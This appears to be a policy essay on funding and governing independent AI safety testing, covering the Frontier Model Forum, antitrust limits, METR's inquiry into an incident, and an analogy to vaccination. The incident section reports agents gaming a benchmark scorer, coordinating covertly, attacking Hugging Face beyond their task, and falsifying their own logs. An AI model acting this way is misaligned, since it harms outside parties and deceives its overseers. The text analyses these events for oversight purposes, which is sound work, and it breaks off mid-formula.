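The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that by February 2026 members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this helped firms improve their protections. It does not give the number of reports or describe an attack that one of them stopped. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also found very few public details about how the exchange works. The evidence that it works therefore comes from the Forum itself, though six competitors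 would probably not keep up an exchange that none of them found useful.

Excluding non-members can also leave their models open to attacks that members already know about, since a jailbreak that works on members' models may work on theirs. Sending the warning to one more firm costs almost nothing. The Forum plans a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. If it gives them free access, it will protect more people but give members less reason to keep paying.

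Setting common test standards is another good use of a club, even when the club gives the standards away. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for scoring jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, what range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Without a common method, two firms may rate the same jailbreak differently, and engineers may patch a trivial one before a dangerous one.

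Anyone can read the framework, so it is a public good. But the members have selfish reasons to publish it, because a few experts can write it fairly cheaply, each member gains from having it, and it becomes more useful to each as more firms adopt it. It is not yet known whether the scores are reliable, and the Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

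### The AI Safety Fund

Research that mainly protects outsiders costs more and benefits members less. The Forum supports such research mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with money from the four founding companies and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The annual report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative but does not list the companies' and donors' shares separately.

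The first round of grants gave 4 million dollars to 12 recipients. A second round, in November 2025, gave just over 5.2 million dollars to 11 more. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, these 11 were chosen from more than 100 proposals. One grant went to Apollo Research for tools that monitor AI agents for scheming, and another to the University of Illinois for tests of the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.

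The two rounds leave at most about 2.8 million of the 12 million, before running costs. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only these rounds and described the remaining money as reserved for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. The 12 million from four companies and four donors averages 4 million a year over the three years since the fund began.

The fund has also become less independent of the companies. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but in June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so an organization whose directors come from AI developers now oversees grants for testing AI developers' models.

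The fund has nevertheless paid for work that a strictly selfish club might not. The non-profit SecureBio used a grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Developers, regulators and academics can use the test, and it may protect anyone who could catch an engineered virus.

Such work tends to be short of money because most of the people it protects have no seat on the board. In the five-developer example, even a club that served its members perfectly would spend only a fifth of the efficient budget. Donors such as the Packard Foundation can make up part of the difference because they care about outsiders, but nothing obliges them to keep giving.

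Incident response has the same problem. The Forum's brief on the subject leaves response mainly to the affected developer's staff, with help from outside lawyers, investigators and, in serious cases, government. The Forum can warn its members about an attack, but its $3 million a year would not pay for many on-call engineers to contain one.

### How competition law gets in the way

Rivals that cooperate too closely can break competition (antitrust) law. Felstead argues that fear of breaking it may deter useful safety work even when that work is legal. If two developers test each other's unreleased models, each learns something about what the other will sell and when. If they also agree to hold back any model that fails, they have agreed, like a cartel, to supply less.

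Felstead is mainly interested in direct cooperation of this kind, because he thinks two laboratories can exchange expertise and make binding commitments in ways that a body like the Forum cannot. He also lists pooling computing power for safety work, building models together to use in tests, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Regulators might suspect the participants of restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging commercially sensitive information.

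His remedies are meant to clarify the limits of competition law while keeping its core. Congress could protect defined kinds of cooperation through safe harbours modelled on existing statutes for information sharing and joint research. Regulators could also publish guidance on what they would permit, as Anthropic asked them to in 2024.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms, and limits the damages a venture can face if it has notified the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protection is only partial, and that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation.

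This became an active dispute in 2026. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. But according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Anthropic proposed a limited waiver, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the three companies could cooperate on safety without one.

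Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects replies from current and former officials, most of them sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established firms would use it to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. The division's current head offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

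The officials are probably right about warnings and test methods. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, and the Forum has run its own exchange since 2025 without an exemption. Felstead's worry is stronger when a model's sale depends on a joint test, because the 2014 statement does not settle how antitrust law treats release dates or the pace of development. Clear guidance on those issues would help, but it would not make developers pay to protect outsiders.

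### A fund that chooses the assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the Forum pay for much more testing. Each leading company would put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, and the Forum would provide the initial funding. The fund, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the assessors, because assessors who depend on a developer for income have a reason to be lenient.

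Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They think this arrangement would also ease antitrust concerns. The non-profit would set entry standards for assessors, reassign them after a fixed period with one company, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's role in the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, though Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published.

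They estimated that each company would contribute about 10 to 50 million dollars, based on capital spending of 19 to 100 billion. Spending has since grown: in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the four companies planned to spend a combined 725 billion dollars that year, as of their first-quarter results. A 0.05% contribution would yield 362.5 million dollars, or an average of about 91 million per company.

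That is too high, because the rule covers only spending on general-purpose AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all four companies buy equipment for other kinds of computing. Koivula and Tlaie's own estimate has the same flaw, since it applies the percentage to total capital spending. The yield depends heavily on how much of the 725 billion counts:

| Share that counts as general-purpose AI | Yearly total | Average per company |
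|---|---|---|
| All | $362.5 million | $91 million |
| Half | $181 million | $45 million |
| One fifth | $72.5 million | $18 million |

Even in the lowest row, one year's income would be six times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total. The true share is hard to establish because the same data centre can train a frontier model one month and run a retailer's website the next, and each company would benefit from a narrow definition.

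Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, which appears as capital spending in the accounts of cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A developer could train one of the most dangerous models in the world and owe very little. Charging for computing power used, whether owned or rented, would fix this, provided that the fund did not charge both the cloud company and the developer for the same machines.

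### If one large developer stays out

Koivula and Tlaie compare their fund to the TÜV, the German inspection system that began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865. Boiler owners had a strong reason to join, because an exploding boiler wrecks its owner's premises. A developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but the hospital suffers most of the damage.

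In the five-developer example, a developer that stops paying its $4 million while the others keep paying ends up about $3.1 million better off. Each of the other four loses $0.9 million, and the rest of the world loses about $17.9 million.

The fund could keep developers contributing by offering a benefit it can withhold from those that don't, such as a certificate that customers or insurers demand. In this example, the certificate would have to be worth at least $3.1 million to each developer. It won't be worth that much if customers will buy uncertified models.

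The missing developers vary from one scheme to the next. Meta belongs to the Forum but is not among the three companies behind a new standards body, which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. A Chinese account of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments. Google and Meta also did not sign a voluntary declaration that includes some independent testing, although 10 other AI companies did, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada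 signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

If a developer refuses to take part, more money from the other developers cannot fully make up for it, because assessors need that developer's permission to test its model before release. After release, they can buy access like any other customer.

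## Donated testing and investigation: METR and the Hugging Face inquiry

Outside evaluators usually depend on developers for both money and permission to test. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise paid the agencies that rated securities, so an agency with strict standards risked losing business to a more lenient one.

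An evaluator can avoid this pressure by relying on donations, as the American non-profit METR does. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of a serious incident at OpenAI, and it took no fee for the work. But OpenAI supplied the computing power, chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report.

### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

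A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166, or just over two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropists, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also counts only a few specialized private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and notes that they often focus on particular risks. If one of them closed, there might be nobody with its expertise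 outside the developers and governments.

An evaluator can depend heavily on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a grant of 22.7 million dollars from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, could hardly replace that with small gifts. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a larger system of assessments.

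The map of system cards covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts evaluations, not dollars, so a short benchmark run counts as much as a month of expert work. Developers probably run many internal tests that they never report, which would make the true internal share higher than 68%. But some outside tests also never appear in a system card because the developer was not involved.

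### METR's funding rules

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It got its first large-scale funding through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organization TED. Its other supporters include the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, both of which also gave to the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The UK's AI Security Institute supports it too, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

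METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of companies that develop frontier AI. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an earlier appeal by METR's founder, described a less strict rule that allowed some donations from such employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding. The current rule is better because employees often own shares in the company they work for.

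METR does accept free access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and developers charge for them by the million. Free tokens give a developer less power over METR than cash would, because METR cannot pay salaries with them. But METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it would have to raise more money if developers stopped providing them.

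Access to models matters more than tokens. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three, produced without company involvement, covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download.

An evaluator that refuses fees also saves developers from paying for testing. In the five-developer example, a philanthropist who valued testing at 10 ln G million dollars would provide $10 million, and the developers would add nothing. The total would still be only a tenth of the efficient amount.

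### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

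Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they looked for ways to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

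### Six days at OpenAI

METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening, planning to spend two days on its premises.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and soon added about 200 more. On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

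OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them a much larger set of transcripts. With about 1,300 in all, they could match 99 out of 100 sampled messages to an agent. They learned only on this third visit, after the two days originally planned, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They found clear evidence of this in about 7% of the transcripts.

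The three investigators could not read all this material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI also raised their rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and let them use the model without the filters that normally block material about cyberattacks. Another donor could have paid for the credits, but only OpenAI could raise the limit or lift the filters.

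METR published its report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists METR's report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

### What the investigators could establish

The investigators thought their transcripts captured a little over 90% of what agents did on the main message board during the attack, which is enough to support their main findings about how many agents took part and how they cooperated. They were less sure about rare behavior and anything the agents had deliberately hidden. The falsified records they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification elsewhere.

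The investigators also had doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did their reading. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an attacking agent had given malicious code a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, especially since copies of it had joined the attack.

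A model from another company would have been a useful check. But the transcripts contained trade secrets, so OpenAI would probably have refused to send them to a competitor. It might have let the investigators run a downloadable model on its own machines.

OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators had no access to it. They could study the reasons its agents had written down but could not put the model in a new situation to see whether it would do something worse.

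### Who bore the costs

The costs fell on several parties:

| Party | Costs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 400,000 dollars of credits, staff time for the inquiry, and its own investigation and repairs |
| Hugging Face | Cutting off the attack and dealing with its effects, before any compensation |
| METR | Two investigators' time and most of the work on the report, paid for by donations |
| Redwood Research | Its chief scientist's time, less anything METR paid him |
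| The public | A small share of METR's budget through government support, and any risk that the inquiry did not examine |

If all three investigators were present throughout, they spent a combined 18 working days on site, and the credits came to about 22,000 dollars per investigator per day. That is probably far more than their salaries, but the price of the credits may overstate what it cost OpenAI to run the model.

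*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI supplied the credits for an inquiry into its own agents. This was a problem because OpenAI could decide whether to pay, and how much, while the investigators were still working. It was acceptable for the responsible company to bear the cost, and fairer than making donors or Hugging Face pay.

Hugging Face had no such choice. Its losses were an externality of OpenAI's testing, as were those of another company's customer, whose rented computer the agents broke into and used. The published report, by contrast, is a public good, because any developer can learn from it how its own agents might cooperate in unintended ways without paying METR or hosting an investigator.

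### Why unpaid does not mean independent

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access to AI developers that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, has to airlines. The reader thought the law should require this access after serious enough incidents if developers would not grant it voluntarily.

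The terms restricted the inquiry a good deal. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorized message boards that agents had used during training since May and their continued break-in to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about which agents were involved and how they behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the topics excluded: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A hospital or bank worried about the next escape would most want answers on these excluded topics.

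OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the published version, which paraphrases some of the others.

METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It says this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Refusing fees cannot remove this pressure, because METR may still lose its next invitation if it offends a developer, much as a rating agency may lose its next fee if it offends a bank.

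The report still contained findings unfavorable to OpenAI. It described hundreds of the company's agents knowingly joining an attack, and it published evidence that agents had tampered with their records. The investigators asked for more data when the first sets proved incomplete, and OpenAI eventually provided most of it. They also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they noted. Readers have to take their word for that, but a false statement would badly damage METR's reputation.

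The reader on LessWrong was right that OpenAI controlled the inquiry, but there is still good reason to trust the findings on the questions the investigators examined, allowing for GPT-5.6 Sol's errors. The report gives no reassurance about OpenAI's safeguards, because the investigators had agreed not to assess them.

### Routine investigations and a standing budget

METR wants such investigations to become routine. Shortly before the inquiry began, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic logs of incidents in which their agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations, or at least review them. METR wanted the investigations to establish what "motives" led an agent to misbehave and how its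 training and conditions of use produced those motives. The OpenAI inquiry covered the agents' motives but excluded how training had produced them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens of other incidents that could be investigated. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the report. If outside inquiries happen only by invitation, a developer can invite investigators to examine incidents that look like bad luck and keep quiet about those that suggest it was careless. A shared log would make this harder if someone outside the company could see it.

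Regular investigations would also take more money. Six inquiries of the same size each year would use $2.4 million of credits, not counting salaries. That is most of the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue of $3 million.

With a standing budget, METR could have kept investigators available and paid for the credits itself. It could also have planned from the start to stay longer than two days, though OpenAI would still have had to agree. Extra staff could have checked more of GPT-5.6 Sol's work by hand.

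People could not have read all the transcripts themselves. METR describes most of them as very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, one transcript would take 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. All 1,300 would take about 195,000 hours, or around 100 years of full-time work. Any investigation on this scale will depend on AI, so part of a standing budget should go to testing the models that do the reading. For example, investigators could plant known acts of deception in a set of transcripts and count how many the model finds.

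The money could come from developers instead of donors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests that the leading developers could pay into a trust, as Meta does for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. The trust keeps the Board's money separate from Meta's but still relies on Meta to replenish it. A trust with several contributors would depend less on any one of them, and investigators would not have to ask the company under investigation for credits.

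Only a developer or a law could grant the right to choose the questions, see all the relevant records and publish without the developer's approval. Neither donors nor a trust could buy it. Stan also reports that California's legislature passed a bill to certify independent evaluators. That bill deals with who may test models, and certification alone would not have given evaluators access to OpenAI's records.

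Developers might accept stronger terms more readily before an incident than after one. If five of them signed the same agreement in advance, none would know whose agents would cause the next breach, and each would have some reason to want a thorough inquiry into the other four. A developer that already knew of serious problems in its own systems would have the most reason not to sign.

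## Vaccination as an argument for compulsion, and where the comparison fails

A developer that stays out of a voluntary testing scheme may endanger other people, just as someone who refuses a vaccine may. Many governments respond to vaccine refusal by keeping unvaccinated children out of school. If the two situations are alike, the arguments for compulsory vaccination also support compulsory testing. The two situations differ in several ways, but most of the differences strengthen the case for compelling AI developers.

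### How one vaccination protects other people

R0 is the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity. If R0 is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. Suppose a share p of the population has had a vaccine that always works. Only the other 1 − p can catch the disease, so each case infects R0(1 − p) people. The outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1, which happens when p exceeds 1 − 1/R0. This immunity threshold is two thirds when R0 is 3, and about 93% for measles, which has an R0 of around 15.

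If the disease circulates permanently, a standard model puts the lifetime risk for someone without the vaccine at 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)) until coverage reaches the threshold. With an R0 of 3, this gives:

| Share with the vaccine | People infected by one case | Risk for someone without the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 52% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 17% |
| 67% | 1.0 | 0 |

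Each vaccination lowers the risk for unvaccinated people, and this benefit is an externality. *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* treats the population's immunity as a public good. The risk also falls faster as coverage rises. The first 30 percentage points of coverage lower it by about 14 points, while going from 50% to 60% lowers it by about 17.

### Why self-interest stops short of the threshold

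Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, asked how many parents would vaccinate if each considered only the risk to their own child. Let r be the danger parents see in the vaccine divided by the danger they see in the disease. If r is 0.1, they think catching the disease is ten times as bad as having the vaccine. They vaccinate as long as the child's chance of infection is greater than r, so coverage settles where the two are equal:

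p = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

With an R0 of 3 and an r of 0.1, coverage is 63%, just below the 67% needed. Coverage stays below the threshold for any r above zero, so self-interest alone cannot eradicate the disease.

Bauch and Earn also found that vaccine scares tend to reduce coverage most for very infectious diseases such as measles. In their model, if parents come to believe that the vaccine is as dangerous as the disease, coverage falls to zero from 63% when R0 is 3, and from 93% when R0 is 15. Reassuring parents afterwards does not easily restore coverage.

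In *Disease Eradication*, the economists Geoffard and Philipson (1995) found a similar obstacle in vaccine markets. If everyone else is protected, the last customer gains nothing by buying the vaccine, so eradication removes the demand it depends on. There are exceptions, such as an outbreak in which people infected before the vaccine arrived can still pass the disease on, so even the last customer may want protection.

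A law that covers only some people may achieve nothing. If it required vaccination for 40% of children in the example above, other parents would vaccinate less until total coverage returned to 63%. The five developers would likewise contribute less to testing if tax money also funded it.

These results assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *A simulation analysis to characterize the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour*, note that voluntary vaccination can sometimes eradicate a disease when people mostly meet the same few contacts. A parent whose neighbour's child is ill has a strong reason to vaccinate even if the disease is rare nationally. Trust, social norms and misinformation also affect the decision, according to *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*.

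### Why compelling everyone can be worse than free choice

*Externalities and compulsary vaccinations* (Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator, 1991) showed that, in a very general class of models, compelling everyone to be vaccinated is worse than leaving people free to choose. For example, if the vaccine always works, people who choose it are safe whatever others do, so they gain nothing when the law compels the rest. The people who would have refused are worse off, because they preferred the risk of infection to the vaccine.

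But free choice is not ideal either, because people who refuse endanger each other. Take 300 people facing a disease with an R0 of 3 that costs each patient $1,000. Vaccination costs 180 of them $50 each in time and discomfort, and costs the other 120 people $300 each because they react badly to it. If only the 180 choose it, each of the others faces a 17% risk, worth about $167, and still prefers to refuse. The total costs are:

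| Policy | People who have the vaccine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 180 | $29,000 |
| Everyone compelled | 300 | $45,000 |
| Just enough to reach the threshold | 200 | $15,000 |

A tax of just under $300 on refusal, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would produce the cheapest outcome. About 20 of the 120 would accept the vaccine, and the other 100 would pay the tax. Brito and colleagues likewise conclude that taxes and subsidies can produce the best allocation. *Simple economics of vaccination* adds penalties of this kind to Bauch and Earn's model.

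Vaccines sometimes fail, so vaccinated people may still benefit when others are vaccinated. In *The Economics of Vaccination*, Chen and Toxvaerd (2014) find that the best level of vaccination is generally higher than the level a market produces, and they list imperfect vaccines among the reasons a market can fail to reach it.

The argument against compelling everyone is much weaker for AI, because a developer that tests its own model is not protected from a rival's untested one. Differences in cost still matter, though. There is little reason to make a small firm pay for an expensive test of a model too weak to do serious harm.

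### The libertarian case for compulsion

Most libertarians deny that the state may restrict liberty just to make people better off, so they would not accept herd immunity alone as a reason for compulsory vaccination. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air. She argues that both endanger bystanders, which no one has a right to do. On this view, compulsory vaccination protects possible victims and does not force anyone to serve the common good.

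Bernstein (2017), in *The Implications of Libertarianism for Compulsory Vaccination*, describes two difficulties with justifying compulsion by the risk to others. The first is that libertarians defend the right to own cars and guns, which endanger others far more than an unvaccinated person does. The second is that one person's refusal adds very little risk, since the danger arises only when many people refuse.

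The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid both difficulties in *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016). His "clean hands principle" forbids people from joining in when a group wrongly imposes harm or risk on others. He imagines ten sharpshooters about to shoot an innocent child, where each shot would be enough to kill. An eleventh shooter would not change the outcome, but it would be wrong for him to join in, and others could use force to stop him. Brennan accepts driving because he counts a risk as acceptable if everyone benefits from being exposed to it, and he thinks everyone benefits from a system in which people may drive. Going unvaccinated seems to impose a risk without any such benefit.

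Bernstein replies that asking whether everyone benefits brings welfare back into an argument that was not supposed to rely on it. He also thinks Brennan's principle would allow too much regulation. One fuel-inefficient car does negligible environmental damage, but many together do a great deal, so the principle would let a government ban them all. The welfare objection is more serious, because the car objection counts against Brennan only for people who already think such a ban would be wrong.

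Flanigan's argument applies more easily to AI developers than to patients. A single untested model could be dangerous even if every other developer were careful, so compelling its developer to test would not require the clean hands principle. Developers could still reply that everyone gains from AI, as everyone gains from driving, and Nozick left open how much risk people must tolerate. But a farmer who benefits from an AI model does not obviously benefit from its developer's decision to skip the test.

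These arguments support making a developer test its own model at its own expense, but not taxing the farmer to pay for the test, since the farmer has endangered nobody.

### AI has no immunity threshold

Suppose an untested developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a tested one has a 1% chance, and the chances are independent. These figures are invented. The chance that all five tested developers avoid a disaster is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance that at least one causes a disaster. With some of the five untested, the chance is higher:

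| Untested developers | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% |

When R0 is 3, vaccinating two-thirds of the population is enough for herd immunity, so a vaccination law can allow some exemptions and still prevent outbreaks. But testing the last of these five developers lowers the risk by 8.6 percentage points, more than testing any of the others did, so a testing law that exempted one developer would nearly triple the risk.

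The table assumes that the models fail independently. If all five shared a hidden flaw, they might fail together, and the chance of at least one disaster would be lower than in the table. Adding developers raises the risk even if all of them test, and with 20 developers it reaches 18.2%.

A parent has less reason to vaccinate when other parents do, but a developer may have more reason to test when other developers do. Suppose there are five developers, a test costs $7 million, and the first disaster would cost each developer $100 million, whoever caused it. If nobody else tests, testing saves a developer only about $5.9 million in expected losses, because a rival may well cause the disaster anyway. If the other four all test, it saves about $8.6 million. The five could therefore end up either all testing or all not testing.

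*The Vaccination Game* (2005) finds that a vaccine that sometimes fails can create similar incentives, and compares them to those in airline security. An airline gains less from screening its own passengers' bags if another airline may transfer an unscreened bag onto its planes. In such cases, a few participants taking precautions can lead the rest to do the same. If a law made two of the five developers test, a third would choose to test because it would save about $7.1 million by doing so, and the other two would follow.

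Developers would test voluntarily only if the test cost less than they expected it to save them. If it cost $9 million, none would, even if a disaster would cost outsiders billions.

### Other differences between a vaccine and a test

Vaccination mainly protects the person vaccinated, so voluntary coverage in the vaccination example reaches 63%, close to the 67% needed for eradication. In the five-developer example, developers acting alone provide only $4 million of the efficient $100 million, because most of the benefit of each developer's spending goes to others.

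Israel's 2013 oral polio campaign is closer to AI testing. Most of the children already had protection from an injected vaccine, and the oral drops were mainly meant to stop them passing on the virus. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* reports a telephone survey of 1,015 parents. The best-fitting model included a motive to protect others, with only some parents understanding that this was the campaign's purpose. Some people will evidently act for strangers when the burden is small. A test that delays a product by three months is a much greater burden on a company than the drops were on a parent.

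Voluntary agreement is more feasible for AI than for vaccination, because five developers can negotiate a contract and millions of parents cannot. But the developers would consider only their own benefits, so their funding would still stop at 20 million dollars. Compulsion is also easier with AI, since a government can inspect five companies more easily than it can check every child's medical records.

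Vaccination also differs from AI testing because people who decline a vaccine do not create measles, while AI developers create the risk their models pose. Governments often subsidise vaccines, and a similar subsidy for testing could attract more developers. If free tests drew five more developers into a market of five, the combined risk would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%, even with all ten tested. Charging developers for their tests, or for the risk that remains, avoids this. Public money is better spent on test methods that anyone can use.

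Researchers can measure how well a vaccine works by comparing infections among people who have and have not had it. Two doses of measles vaccine protect most people for life. An AI test reveals a problem in one model, and the risk falls only if the developer fixes it. Nobody has measured a fall in risk from AI testing like the one from 10% to 1% in the example. AI testing also has no end point like the eradication of smallpox, which allowed vaccination to stop. Each new model needs another test, so testing needs a steady income.

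Vaccines and AI tests can both cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine occasionally spreads and becomes dangerous again, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. A law that compels testing should therefore set standards for running the tests safely.

Many people who accept that vaccines work still object to a law that makes them undergo a medical procedure. This objection does not apply to AI testing, which does not interfere with anyone's body. An evaluator could still leak a company's trade secrets or let thieves steal a model. These risks are good reasons to impose strict confidentiality and security rules on evaluators, but much weaker reasons to refuse a test altogether. Someone who opposes compulsory vaccination because of bodily integrity can therefore consistently support compulsory AI testing.

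### A race with a shared hazard

AI developers are competing for a prize, unlike parents deciding whether to vaccinate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three laboratories that all lose what they have at stake if any of them causes a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. In the main version of the model, going faster is more dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research.

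Gan defines the hazard as the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Hazards add up across laboratories and over time to a total H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

A laboratory that speeds up gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but counts only its own loss if a catastrophe results, which is a third of the three laboratories' combined loss. Finishing sooner also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce H before a laboratory would accept it:

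Nr + κ(N − 1)π

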